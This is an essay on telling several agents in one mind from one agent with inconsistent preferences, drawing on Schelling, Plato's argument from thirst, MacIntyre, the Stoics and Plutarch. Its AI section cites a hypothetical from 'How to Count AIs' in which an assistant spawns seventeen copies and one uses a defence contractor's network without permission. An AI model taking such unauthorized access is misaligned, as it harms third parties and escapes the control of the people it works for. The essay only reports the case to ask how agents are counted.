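# How to tell competing agents within one mind or system from one agent with inconsistent preferences

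## Inconsistent preferences, separate parts and separate agents

People sometimes both want and reject the same thing, and some AI systems behave similarly. Philosophers have long treated such conflicts as evidence about the structure of the mind. Economists have had more trouble with them, because most economic theory assumes one chooser with one set of aims. In both fields, the question is whether the conflict is within one agent or between several, and how to tell.

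A smoker who is trying to quit reaches for a cigarette, then pulls her hand back. There are three possible explanations. She may be one agent with inconsistent preferences, who herself wants both to smoke the cigarette and never to smoke again. She may be one agent with several working parts, such as a habit mechanism that makes her reach whenever she sees a packet and a control mechanism that stops her. Or her body may contain more than one agent, with one seeking nicotine and another seeking a long life.

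The movement of the hand fits all three, and so do longer episodes. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in the kitchen disposal in self-disgust and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. He wrote that such people behave as if they had two selves, "one who wants clean lungs and long life and ...". In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) did not commit himself on whether the two selves are real, but he admitted that he had begun to wonder whether there was any reason to exclude the possibility.

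### Preferences that do not fit together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Wanting a cigarette after dinner more than going without one is a preference in this sense, but simply liking cigarettes is not, because it involves no comparison.

An agent has inconsistent preferences when it cannot satisfy them all or cannot put them in one stable ranking. Mild cases are common. An architect may prefer one design for its looks and another for its cost. Philosophers call these partial preferences because each concerns a single aspect of the choice. An architect who weighs the aspects and settles on the cheaper design prefers it "all things considered", even with some regret about the looks. Many smokers have similarly weighed their enjoyment of the taste against their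 fear of disease and decided which matters more.

In the more serious form, the agent has no stable ranking. A standard example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay a dealer to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She then has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

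A ranking can also change with time. Schelling distinguished ordinary changes of mood, where a person wants her later wishes to count, from cases where she now prefers that her later preference go unsatisfied. Someone who expects to want a late film tonight will normally ask for a hotel room with a television. In the cases that interested Schelling, she asks for a room without one because she expects to want the film. He said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

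Preferences can also be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she rated the two losses equally, any small advantage on one side should decide her preference, but it may well not. Sometimes further reflection would reveal a ranking she already had. Sometimes she could settle the matter in more than one way, and sometimes she has no common scale for comparing the options. A smoker who has never made up her mind about quitting may hesitate to smoke for this reason alone, in which case her hesitation would not be evidence of a second agent.

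Schelling considered explaining the smoker as a single agent who discounts the future, giving less weight to a benefit the longer she must wait for it, and whose discount rate jumps when a cigarette is near. He was doubtful, because a person who gives in tonight while knowing that she will feel disgust tomorrow would need a rate of something like 100 percent an hour, which he said compounds to an annual figure too large for his calculator. That is a good objection to a constant hourly rate, but it has less force against an agent that discounts very steeply over the next few minutes and gently over the following decades. Such an agent can sincerely resolve at breakfast not to smoke after dinner, then reverse its ranking when dinner is over. The smoker at the disposal unit is therefore weaker evidence for two selves than she first seems.

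### Parts and agents

A part is a component of a mind or system that can have a state the rest lacks. A stomach is a part of a body, since it can be inflamed while the lungs are healthy. Nobody concludes from this that the stomach is an agent, even though it does complicated work that its owner cannot stop at will.

An agent chooses what to do based on its own goals and information. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines this more exactly with three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's example, a man believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The stomach has no such states. It releases acid when food arrives, without representing where the food is or what else it might do.

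Philosophers disagree about how much is required for something to be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from the broad idea of a being with the capacity to act. It also reports a minimal account on which even bacteria qualify, because they regulate their exchanges with the environment in a way that keeps them in existence. On that account, some of the cells in a smoker's body might be agents too, but that would not help much to explain why her hand moved as it did.

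A sub-agent is a part that is itself an agent. A sales manager, for example, is part of a company and has her own aims and knowledge. The company may be an agent as well. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and that this is a provisional reason to accept that they have goals. The pedestrians in a street are also a collection of agents, but they do not together form a larger one. So we cannot work out how many agents a system contains by counting its parts, and finding sub-agents does not mean that the larger agent does not exist. According to List, an organisation can still act as one even when its members are in a power struggle.

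Showing that a mind has parts does not show that any part is an agent, though the two claims are easily confused. Plato argued that inner conflict shows the soul is divided, because one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at once in the same respect. If sound, an argument of this kind establishes only that the soul has parts. Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objects to a similar confusion in theories that look for one mental state to play the role of the agent. Agents deliberate, decide and act, but desires and cravings do not.

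In the smoker's case, a separate part and a separate agent need different evidence. Suppose her hand goes to the packet while she is absorbed in a phone call, and she is surprised to find it there. That is some evidence for a part, namely a habit mechanism that can run without the rest of her, but not that the mechanism has goals or knowledge of its own. The trip to find an open shop takes planning, and Schelling remarked that the supposedly weak "flesh" is often as ingenious as the "spirit" it is evading. But the planning draws on the smoker's ordinary knowledge of the streets and of closing times, which she also uses to buy milk. A single agent whose preferences had reversed would search in the same way. Evidence for a second agent would have to tie the goal and the information to something narrower than the whole person.

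### What a test has to do

A criterion for counting agents should rely on evidence that someone can obtain. At least in principle, an investigator can examine what a system does, what it reports, how it is built, and how it responds when an experimenter changes its situation. A criterion that depended on a hidden fact with no effect on any of these would leave every hard case unresolved.

A test should also get the number of parts or agents right, and it can fail in two ways. *Over-generation* is finding more than there are. Consider a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. In each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive, so her preferences are circular. In a well-known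 voting paradox, three voters with consistent rankings produce a majority preference that is circular in the same way. A test that inferred three agents from the circle would be right about the voters but clearly wrong about the buyer, who is one agent.

*Under-generation* is finding fewer parts or agents than there are. A rule of one agent for each human body would be quick to apply, but it would settle the smoker's case by definition and could never detect a second agent in one body, even if there were one. Economists have made this kind of mistake. Schelling pointed out that their textbooks long treated the consumer as a single person, although many consumer decisions are made by families whose members share an income and do not always agree.

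The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing is an agent if treating it as one yields useful and plentiful predictions. Anyone can apply this popular test to the smoker by observing her, but it may not show how many agents she contains. An observer may predict her behavior about equally well by treating her as one agent with changing tastes or as two agents with fixed tastes who take turns. If so, both descriptions pass the test, and we need another way to choose between them.

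Finally, a criterion should not assume its answer in the way it describes the case. Ordinary speech makes this difficult because, as Roelofs observes in *You are both one self and many selves*, people commonly say they are at war with themselves, or that a part of them wants something and another part disagrees. An investigator who calls the two sides "voices" or "selves" has already given each a point of view, so she counts two because of the words she chose. "A desire to smoke" and "an intention to quit" are safer descriptions, since one agent can have both. Roelofs adds that theories differ over what a self is. Some identify it with something that mental processes produce, such as a personality or a continuous stream of memories, while others identify it with whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible. Inner conflict is much better evidence for several selves on theories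 of the first type, because two personalities could be at odds within a single underlying system.

### What depends on the count

The most immediate difference is in what an observer should predict. An observer who takes the smoker to be one agent with one goal will look for the plan that serves that goal best. If two agents take turns in control, Schelling argued, the observer should expect something closer to a strategic game, in which the agent now in charge tries to limit what the other can do later. Refusing to keep cigarettes in the house, even though it removes an option, makes sense both as a move in that game and as a precaution by one agent who foresees a change in her own ranking, so the tactic alone does not show whether there are one or two agents.

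Whether someone is one agent or two also affects whose interests a bystander should consider. Schelling's example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which the crew hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them to stop, but afterwards he bears no grudge. If he is one agent, his later attitude is decent evidence that the crew served him well, but if he is two, the agent who approves gained a life while the other suffered the pain and protested. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case. He came to think that he could not weigh an hour of agony against survival for himself, any more than he could for two other people, and that he was simply taking a side when he favoured the Ahab who wants to live.

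The distinction also matters for responsibility. Under American law as Schelling described it, a person cannot sign a contract that lets a weight-loss camp hold her there after she asks to leave. The law treats the woman who signed and the woman who wants to go home as one person, who can release herself from her own promise. If they were two agents, they would be more like two parties to an agreement, and the one who signed might have a grievance against the one who left.

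The same issue is less familiar in AI systems and probably harder. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Developers adjust the weights by training the model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text, and then by training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own conversation or task, and many instances can run on the same weights at once. Each instance writes by *sampling*, which means that it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The same request can therefore produce different answers.

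Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One of the AIs involved then uses a defence contractor's network without permission. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent, since they began as identical, or eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. The answer matters to them because a penalty deters an AI agent only if it falls on the agent that did the act. They argue that a court can't simply treat each model, instance or conversation thread as an agent, because goals are not reliably attached to any of these. A cluster of copies may share one goal, have competing goals, or have some mixture of the two.

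## Plato's principle of opposites and the argument from thirst

In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Plato tries to show that the soul, roughly what we would call the mind, has parts. Socrates, Plato's teacher and the dialogue's main speaker, has just divided an ideal city into three classes, and he asks whether each citizen's soul contains the same three elements. He wants to know whether we learn with one part of ourselves, feel anger with another and desire food and sex with a third, or whether the whole soul does each of these things.

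### The principle and its examples

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates lays down a general rule that "the same thing will never do or suffer opposites" at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object (436b–c, trans. Paul Shorey, 1930). "Suffer" here means "undergo". If we find opposites in the soul that meet all three conditions, he adds, we will know that more than one thing was at work.

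The conditions exclude many harmless cases. Soup that is hot at noon and cold by three has opposite properties at different times, and a girl who is taller than her brother but shorter than her mother has them in relation to different people. Neither case is a reason to look for parts.

Socrates explains the remaining condition, "in the same respect", with a man who stands still while moving his hands and head. He says the right description is that one part of the man is at rest and another part is moving. Saying instead that the man is at rest and in motion at once seems to breach the principle. An investigator should therefore treat an apparent breach as a sign that her description is too coarse, and look for a finer one that removes it.

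An imaginary objector then says that a top spinning with its point fixed in one spot is, as a whole, both still and moving. Socrates replies that the top is still with respect to its axis, since it leans to neither side, and moves with respect to its circumference. If it starts to wobble, it is not at rest at all. So a part need not be a removable piece.

Scholars disagree about whether the top is the same kind of case as the man. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, discusses Christopher Bobonich's reading, on which the top is one thing that rotates but does not travel. This reading removes the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of motion rather than different parts of the top. Price objects that Socrates denies that the top as a whole both moves and stays still, and says that the still and moving parts are different. But Price accepts Bobonich's awkward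 observation that a ring, such as a doughnut, can also rotate on the spot, even though the line about which it turns runs through the hole. No part of the ring is at rest, so we may have to say that the whole ring both stays in place and rotates.

The ring is a problem for anyone who wants to use the principle as a test for parts, because an apparent contradiction can be removed without finding parts. If a mind seems to do opposite things, an investigator has to consider whether the whole mind is doing them in two different ways before she concludes that two parts are at work.

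The archer example comes later, in the middle of the discussion of thirst (439b). Socrates says it is not right to say that an archer's hands push the bow away and draw it near at the same time, because one hand pushes and the other pulls. In Duncombe's *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument* (2015), the archer pushes the bow towards the target with one hand and pulls the string towards herself with the other. The example mostly shows why the object must be the same. If one hand pushed a door while the other pulled a rope, there would be no opposition to explain. The archer's hands produce a real opposition because both act on the same bow, and it takes two hands to do this. Even here, "the same object" has to be read somewhat loosely, since the hands touch different places on the bow.

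After answering the objection about the spinning top, Socrates proposes to skip further objections and assume that the principle is true, on the understanding that if it turns out false, everything he has concluded from it must be withdrawn. Bloom (2010), in *Beyond the Hypothesis*, infers that the division of the soul is just as provisional as the principle. In the tenth book of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that the soul is immortal, and Bloom reads this argument as depending on the soul being a unity that nothing can break apart.

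### Things and opposites, propositions and negations

In a note to his translation, Shorey called the principle of opposites the first formulation of the law of contradiction, which philosophers now usually call the law of non-contradiction. The principle and the law are similar, but Duncombe gives two reasons for keeping them separate.

The law of non-contradiction is, roughly, that a proposition and its negation cannot both be true. Plato's principle is instead about things and their properties, and it rules out one thing having opposite properties when the three conditions hold.

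Opposites also differ from negations. Exactly one of a proposition and its negation is true, so either the archer is pushing the bow or she is not. Two opposites cannot both hold, but sometimes neither does, as when an archer with folded arms neither pushes the bow nor pulls it. Likewise, a person can assent to a claim, dissent from it, or have no view.

Barry and Nally (2021), in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, note that a thing's properties determine which propositions about it are true. They argue that Plato's principle of opposites is therefore most naturally read as implying that any breach of it would produce a contradiction. For example, standing still means not moving, so if a thing without parts both stood still and moved, it would be both true and false that it was moving.

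With desire it is much harder. Let W(d) stand for "she wants to drink". There are two ways of adding a "not":

- not-W(d): it is not the case that she wants to drink
- W(not-d): she wants not to drink

The law of non-contradiction rules out W(d) together with not-W(d), but not W(d) together with W(not-d), which are not negations of each other. The difference is easy to miss in English, because "she doesn't want to drink" can mean either that she has no desire to drink or that she has a desire to avoid drinking. Someone in conflict wants to drink and also wants not to drink. Logic alone does not show that a simple thing cannot be in this state, so Plato needs a further reason to rule it out.

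### The argument from thirst

Socrates applies the principle to the soul in several stages, and the wording is dense. Duncombe reconstructs the argument in nine steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nothing single can do or undergo opposites in relation to the same object, in the same respect and at the same time.
2. Desiring something and rejecting it are opposites of this kind.
3. Thirst is the desire for drink.
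4. Some terms are "of" something, as thirst is of drink. If we qualify such a term, its object takes a qualification too. If we leave the term plain, its object is also plain.
5. So plain thirst is a desire for plain drink.
6. Someone is thirsty and at the same time rejects drink.
7. So she both desires plain drink and rejects plain drink.
8. So she does opposite things in relation to the same object.
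9. So she is not a single thing.

Steps 1 to 4 and 6 are premises, and the others follow from them. Step 2 comes from a short exchange in which Socrates groups assent with striving and embracing, and dissent with rejecting and repelling. He places thirst and hunger in the first group and not being willing in the second. Glaucon, who is answering his questions, agrees that the two groups are opposites.

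In step 4, Socrates argues at length that thirst by itself is only for drink, not for a particular kind of drink. He compares it to other cases. The greater is greater than the less, and the much greater is greater than the much less. Knowledge as such is of whatever there is to know, while architecture is knowledge of how to build houses. In the same way, thirst becomes a thirst for something cold only when heat is added to it.

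Plato includes steps 4 and 5 because he expects someone to object that everybody desires good things, so thirst must be a desire for good drink. If that were right, a thirsty woman who refused a cup of foul water would want good drink and reject bad drink. These are different objects, so the principle of opposites would not apply. The two steps are meant to give her thirst and her refusal the same object. Commentators dispute whether they succeed, and whether the argument yields too few parts or too many.

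Step 6 is a claim about what people do. Socrates asks whether thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink, and Glaucon says that many do, and often. Socrates never says why they refuse. Shorey's notes give two examples: King David, who refused water that his soldiers had risked their lives to fetch, and Sir Philip Sidney, who passed his cup to a wounded comrade. In such cases the thirst presumably continues while the person declines the drink. The Stoics later denied that thirst and refusal are ever present together. If they were right, step 6 would be false.

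The nine steps establish only that the thirsty person is not a single thing. Socrates goes further and says that something in her soul tells her to drink while something else forbids it and prevails. He says that the forbidding, when it happens, comes from calculation, and that the pull towards drink comes from "affections and diseases". He calls the source of the calculation the reasoning part and the source of the thirst the appetitive part, and he later adds a third part, spirit, to account for anger. These labels depend on a separate observation about where each impulse comes from and do not follow from the principle of opposites. A reader could accept that observation while doubting the nine steps.

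Plato's wording does not settle whether either part is an agent. Price notes that Plato rarely uses the Greek word for "part" in this discussion and often speaks of the thing "with which" a person reasons or thirsts. Price thinks the parts are certainly agencies, in that they push the person towards action or hold her back, but is less certain that they are agents.

### MacIntyre's objection

MacIntyre (1966), in *A Short History of Ethics*, attacked the argument's central assumption. He imagined a man who wants to drink because he is thirsty and wants not to drink because he suspects the water. According to MacIntyre, Plato assumes that nobody can have both desires at once, just as nobody can move in a given direction and not move in it at the same time.

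One could resist Plato by denying that the man's desires are incompatible. On this view, he wants to quench his thirst and to stay well, and it is just bad luck that this water would quench his thirst but make him ill. MacIntyre thought this too hasty, because the man both wants and fears to drink this particular water, so in a sense the desires do conflict.

MacIntyre's own answer is that Plato misplaces the conflict. The incompatibility, he wrote, "belongs to the possibility of satisfying both desires, not of having both desires". The man's trouble is that he wants both to drink the water and to leave it alone, and he cannot do both.

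Barry and Nally restate the objection by distinguishing an attitude from its content. When someone desires a glass of water, the attitude is desiring, and the content is what would satisfy the desire, namely that she drinks a glass of water. What is true of the content need not be true of the attitude. A person who thinks about the American Civil War today is thinking about something in the nineteenth century, but her thinking takes place in the twenty-first. Plato makes a similar point during the argument from thirst, when Socrates remarks that the knowledge of health and disease is not itself healthy or diseased (438e). Likewise, a desire to drink and a desire not to drink can have contradictory contents without being contradictory states.

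In Plato's principle, "opposites" has to mean states that one simple thing cannot be in at the same time. If he uses the word in a weaker sense for the thirsty man, such as desires that the man cannot jointly satisfy, the conclusion does not follow. If he uses it in the same sense, the argument is valid, but he has given no reason to believe that the thirsty man is in opposite states. This problem lies in step 2 of Duncombe's reconstruction.

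Plato's argument might be helped if the thirsty man had a desire and an aversion, which are different attitudes towards one thing, rather than two desires with conflicting contents. Some of Socrates' language fits this reading. But Barry and Nally argue that in this context the two descriptions are equivalent, because the man rejects the drink after working out what it would do to him, and this reasoning produces a desire not to drink. They also point to a parallel in the tenth book, where a straight stick looks bent in water and a person believes both that it is straight and that it is bent. Both attitudes are beliefs, and only their contents are opposed.

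MacIntyre also thought that Plato misdescribed conflict. Someone with opposed desires has to choose between them. If the desires belong to separate parts, the conflict becomes a tug of war between reason and appetite, and it is hard to see what role is left for the person who chooses. He also disputed that reason is always on the side of restraint. A man with an irrational fear of poison might reflect that he needs to drink and so overcome his fear, in which case the desire for water is the reasonable one. This counts against identifying the soul's parts by which desire wins, though it does not prove that the soul lacks parts.

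How we tell inconsistent preferences from separate parts depends heavily on whether MacIntyre is right. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to smoke it. On MacIntyre's view, she may be one agent, with no relevant division in her, who has two desires and can satisfy only one. Her conflict is then an ordinary case of inconsistent preferences and not evidence of parts. On Plato's view, a mind without parts could not have both desires at once, so every real, simultaneous conflict of this kind proves that the mind has parts. The smoker's behaviour won't settle this dispute, which is over whether having opposed desires is itself a way of being in opposite states, as standing still and moving are.

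Singpurwalla (2010), in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, defends Plato by arguing that he is drawing attention to two different kinds of desire, not just two desires that are hard to combine. Some desires strike us unprompted, such as a sudden wish for ice cream. Others come from reasoning about whether the first kind are worth acting on, and an impulse sometimes persists even after we have decided against it. This is a plausible account of what Plato noticed, and it fits his remark that the refusal comes from calculation. But if the evidence for parts is that desires come from different sources, the argument no longer relies on the principle of opposites, and we would need to know why one undivided mind could not have both kinds of desire.

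### Desires as pushes and pulls

A more direct reply is that MacIntyre relies on a modern picture of desire that Plato did not share. Socrates says that the soul of someone who desires a thing draws it towards itself, and that the soul of someone who rejects a thing thrusts it away. Thirst drives a person to drink "like a beast". If we take this language literally, desire and aversion are something like physical forces or movements, and the pushes and pulls themselves are opposed. Price finds a version of this reading plausible, and credits Hendrik Lorenz with the suggestion that Plato thinks of desire as a kind of motion in the soul.

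Barry and Nally describe this as the view that desires are external relations. A relation between two things is *internal* if it follows from what each is like in itself, and *external* if it does not. For example, an elephant's being larger than a mouse is internal because it follows from their sizes. But we can't tell which of two chairs is to the left of the other from exact descriptions of each chair considered separately, so that relation is external. Physical pushes and pulls are also external, since full descriptions of two bodies in themselves would not include whether one was pushing the other. If desires are like that, a person in conflict stands in two opposite relations to the drink, and there is no separate content in which MacIntyre could locate the conflict.

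To test the idea, Barry and Nally adapt a case from Immanuel Kant, who used opposed forces to criticise Leibniz. They imagine a simple body with two equally strong forces acting on it from the same side. One pushes the body away while the other pulls it back, as gravity might. The forces add up to zero, so the body stays at rest. There is no contradiction in this, and no need to suppose that the body has two parts, one for each force. So if opposed pushes and pulls count as opposites, the principle of opposites is false, because one simple thing can undergo both at once.

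Barry and Nally admit that this objection to the reading is not decisive, since Plato may have been wrong about the principle. But Socrates presents the principle as obvious, so a reading that leaves it open to such a simple counterexample is less plausible.

A defender of the principle could say that a desire is a motion and not a force. Opposed forces can act on a simple body at the same time, but the body has only one velocity at each moment, so it cannot move left and right at once. If each of the thirsty person's desires is a motion of her soul, the principle does require two parts. But we know only that she feels a pull in each direction and leaves the cup alone, and it is hard to see why we should infer two motions from that. An undivided soul under two opposed forces would fit the description just as well, so the comparison with physics does not show that her soul has parts.

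Plato's use of relations to state the principle does not show that he has pushes and pulls in mind, because several of his favourite examples of opposite relations, such as larger and smaller, are internal. People also want things that do not exist and never will, though they cannot push such things or stand to the left of them. This is easy to explain if a desire is a state with conditions that would satisfy it, but difficult if a desire is a literal pull between a person and a thing.

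### What a simple soul would do

Barry and Nally accept MacIntyre's distinction between having two desires and satisfying them, but try to connect the two using the idea of a disposition, a property that we can describe only by mentioning what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A vase is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it on a hard floor. Its shape is not a disposition, because we can describe it without mentioning what the vase would do. Desires have duration, which is not dispositional, but they also dispose people to act. Plato recognised this, since Socrates says that the soul of a thirsty person has an impulse towards drink. Barry and Nally hope that if the contents of two desires contradict each other, the dispositions to act on them will lead a simple soul into a contradiction too.

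Barry and Nally begin with a deliberately crude version. Suppose that whenever someone desires a thing and has the opportunity to bring it about, she brings it about. An opportunity here means only that no physical obstacle stands in the way. Now take a man who wants to drink and wants not to drink. Two statements are true of him:

- If he has the opportunity to drink, he will drink.
- If he has the opportunity not to drink, he will not drink.

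These are consistent with each other. But if a cup of water is in front of him, and nobody is forcing it on him or keeping it from him, he has both opportunities. It follows that he will drink and will not drink, which is a contradiction. The contradiction arises from having the desires, given what desires dispose people to do, so it seems to be what MacIntyre said was missing.

The argument wrongly assumes that people always act on a desire when they have the opportunity. An addict may sincerely want to be sober and have every opportunity, and still fail because she wants the drug more. R. F. Stalley, whose 1975 article Barry and Nally quote, had already pointed out that this crude view has an absurd result: anyone in conflict who could either drink or refrain would have to do both. The reasoning refutes the crude account of desire, since it never uses the assumption that the man is simple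 and would lead to the same absurdity if he had three or more parts.

Barry and Nally repair the account by adding a qualification, so that someone who desires a thing and has the opportunity will bring it about "other things being equal". Fragility needs the same qualification, since a fragile vase will not break if someone catches it. But the repair also seems to remove the contradiction. If the man has a strong desire not to drink as well, then other things are not equal, and his thirst need not lead to drinking.

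To restore the contradiction, they propose that other things are equal when the world cooperates, meaning that nothing distinct from the agent interferes. If a woman wants to run a marathon and the world cooperates, no hurricane or lightning strike will stop her, although a stronger desire to stay in bed still might. Socrates clearly assumes that the world is cooperating with the thirsty man, since it would be ridiculous to say that he doesn't drink because someone tackles him each time he reaches for the cup.

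Barry and Nally argue that the desire not to drink also counts as external to the simple soul that thirsts. Socrates says that the soul of a thirsty person, in so far as it is thirsty, wants only to drink. So we can form a complete idea of a simple soul with this one desire without mentioning any ability to calculate. The desire not to drink comes from calculation, so it is an addition to that soul, and we may set it aside along with external obstacles such as hurricanes. Other things are then equal, and the simple thirsty soul will drink. By the same reasoning, a simple soul that desires not to drink will not drink. A simple soul with both desires would therefore drink and not drink, which is impossible, so the soul in conflict is not simple.

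They consider the objection that at least one of the two dispositions would fail to operate, because contradictions cannot happen. They reply that this brings back the interference they have just excluded. The argument is supposed to look at each desire in isolation, but saying that one disposition blocks the other introduces something independent of the blocked one.

That answer is not convincing. The body under two opposed forces would move right if only the rightward force acted, and left if only the leftward force did. It does not follow that under both forces it would have to move in both directions, or that it must have two parts to avoid doing so. Each prediction holds only if the other force is absent, so we cannot combine them to predict what the body does when both act. Similarly, we cannot infer what the soul does when it has both thirst and caution from what it would do with each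 alone.

Barry and Nally could reply that forces come to a body from outside, while both desires belong to the soul. But that makes it harder to set either desire aside. If the desire not to drink belongs to the same simple soul as the thirst, it is not outside interference, and other things are not equal. If it is outside the soul that thirsts, the person already has something in her besides that soul, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

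They treat it as external because we can think of the thirst without thinking of the calculation. At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that they have not defended the step from this conceptual independence to independence in the soul itself. That step is a large one, since we can understand that a ball is round without thinking about its temperature, but its roundness and its warmth are not in different parts of the ball.

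Socrates gives stronger evidence when he separates spirit from reason. He and Glaucon agree that children are full of anger from birth, while most of them acquire reason late and some perhaps never do, and that animals also have spirit (441a–b). A creature can therefore have spirit without reason. This does not show that the two belong to separate parts in an adult who has both, but observers can check the evidence, and it does not require a contradiction.

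## The same time: simultaneous conflict or rapid change of mind

Plato's argument works only if the thirsty person wants drink and rejects it at the same moment. If she wants it now, rejects it a second later and then wants it again, she does opposite things at different times, which the principle of opposites allows even in a thing without parts. A metronome, for example, swings left and then right with a single arm. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning can favour an action in one sentence and oppose it in the next without the model containing competing agents.

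Instead of raising MacIntyre's objection, Plato's critics can grant that wanting drink and rejecting it are opposite states but deny that anyone is ever in both at once. The Stoics, a philosophical school founded in Athens around 300 BC, took this option.

### The Stoic account and Plutarch's reply

The books of the early Stoics are lost, and an important report of their view comes from an opponent, the Greek essayist Plutarch, a follower of Plato who wrote about four hundred years after the school began. In *On Moral Virtue*, he says that the Stoics did not think passion was essentially different from reason. They held that desire, anger and fear are mistaken judgements made by the whole of the mind's ruling faculty. In their view, when someone seems to be struggling with a desire, her one faculty of reason is switching sides too suddenly for her to notice.

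On this account, a smoker who reaches for a packet judges at that moment that she should smoke, and when she pulls her hand back, she has changed her mind. She is one agent with unstable opinions, so we don't need to divide her into parts to explain her behavior.

Plutarch thought experience contradicted the Stoic claim that a single mind switches rapidly between desire and judgment. He wrote that nobody notices herself changing from desiring to judging. A lover who reasons that he must restrain his love does not stop loving while he reasons, and if he gives in, he still sees that he is making a mistake. Plutarch compared the Stoics to people who watch a hunter struggle with a beast and insist that there is only one body, which is a beast at one moment and a hunter the next.

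The comparison assumes what he needs to prove. We know that a hunter and a beast are two separate things because we can see both at once, in different places. But the Stoics dispute that a desire and the judgement against it are present at once.

Plutarch then considers a better objection, that people are often torn between opinions about what it would be useful to do, yet nobody concludes that they have two faculties of reasoning. He agrees that such deliberation does not divide reason, because one faculty is following different lines of thought. But he thinks a struggle with passion differs in two ways. First, it is painful, whereas Aristotle, Democritus and the Stoic Chrysippus all gave up doctrines without distress, and even with pleasure. Second, a defeated desire goes on resisting reason, whereas an opinion that prevails cancels its rival.

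This admission weakens Plutarch's argument. If being drawn towards two incompatible options is not enough to show two parts, he has only pain and persistence left as evidence. When a deliberation between opinions does hurt, he says that ambition, fear or some other emotion must have influenced it unnoticed. He could say this about any painful conflict between opinions, so none could count against him. Persistence is a better sign because other people can test for it, for example by offering the thirsty person the cup again after she has refused. But one agent can also go on wanting what she has decided against, like the architect who chose the cheaper design and still regretted giving up the better-looking one.

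Some of Plutarch's other evidence does not depend on timing. He points out that people who judge that they should love their parents more than a mistress often cannot do so. Young men who attend a teacher because he is useful to them may become fond of him only later. Plutarch argues that if love were a judgement, it would change when the judgement changed. A Stoic could reply that a man who still prefers his mistress has not really made the judgement he claims. Even so, these cases are reasonable evidence that something besides considered opinion shapes our feelings, even if every inner conflict turned out to be a rapid change of mind.

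### What introspection can show

Plutarch's main evidence is that he cannot feel himself switch. But the Stoics said that the switch is too quick to feel, so his experience would be the same under either theory. Similarly, a spinning propeller looks like a disc however closely you look, although each blade is in only one place at a time. Introspection can probably rule out slow alternation, since a smoker would notice if her craving vanished for ten minutes whenever she thought about her lungs, but it is a poor guide to what happens within a tenth of a second.

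This doesn't show that the Stoics were right. If nobody can notice the alternation, we need some other reason to believe in it. Plutarch reports none, but he was a critic of the Stoics and unlikely to pass on their best arguments.

Whether two desires are simultaneous also depends on whether "desire" means a passing feeling or a standing state. A student who wants to become a doctor still wants this while she is asleep. A smoker's attention may alternate between the pleasure of smoking and the risk of cancer while her desire to smoke and her desire to quit both last all evening.

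Plutarch has a good case if he means standing desires, because the lover surely does not stop loving each time he thinks about something else. But MacIntyre's objection is also strongest for standing desires, because a standing desire is largely a readiness to act, and one undivided thing can be ready to do incompatible things in different circumstances. Momentary impulses to reach for the cup and to push it away look more like true opposites, but it is much harder to show that they occur at the same time.

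### Leontius and the corpses

Plato tells the story of Leontius, who loses a struggle of this kind. Walking up from Piraeus, the port of Athens, he sees corpses at the place of public execution. He wants to look at them and is disgusted at the same time. For a while he fights with himself and covers his face. Then the desire overpowers him, and he runs wide-eyed up to the bodies and tells his eyes to take their fill of the fine sight. Socrates uses the story to distinguish appetite from spirit, which he takes to be the source of the disgust.

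Many readers also see it as a case of akrasia, or acting against one's judgement of what is best. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, distinguishes strict from weak akrasia. In strict akrasia, a person deliberately and without compulsion does one thing while still believing that another option would be better overall. In weak akrasia, either a desire changes her judgement before she acts or she acts on impulse before forming one, so she does not act against a judgement she holds at the time. If a desire changed her judgement, she will typically change it back later and feel regret.

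A smoker who lights a cigarette while still convinced that she shouldn't shows strict akrasia. She shows weak akrasia if she first persuades herself that one cigarette is worth it, then returns to her old opinion an hour later.

Gabriela Carone, whose reading Bobonich disputes, holds that the apparent cases of strict akrasia in the *Republic* are really cases of weak akrasia. She thinks powerful desires cause irrational changes in judgement. On her reading, Leontius has come to think it best to look at the corpses by the time he looks. This is fairly close to the Stoic account, although his change of mind need not be quick or hard to notice.

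Bobonich replies that Leontius calls his eyes *kakodaimones*, a word Plato rarely uses, which means the opposite of "happy". Judging what is good for each part of the soul is reason's job, so when Leontius looks, his reason must still condemn looking. Plato also stresses how long Leontius struggled, so he had time to judge before he acted.

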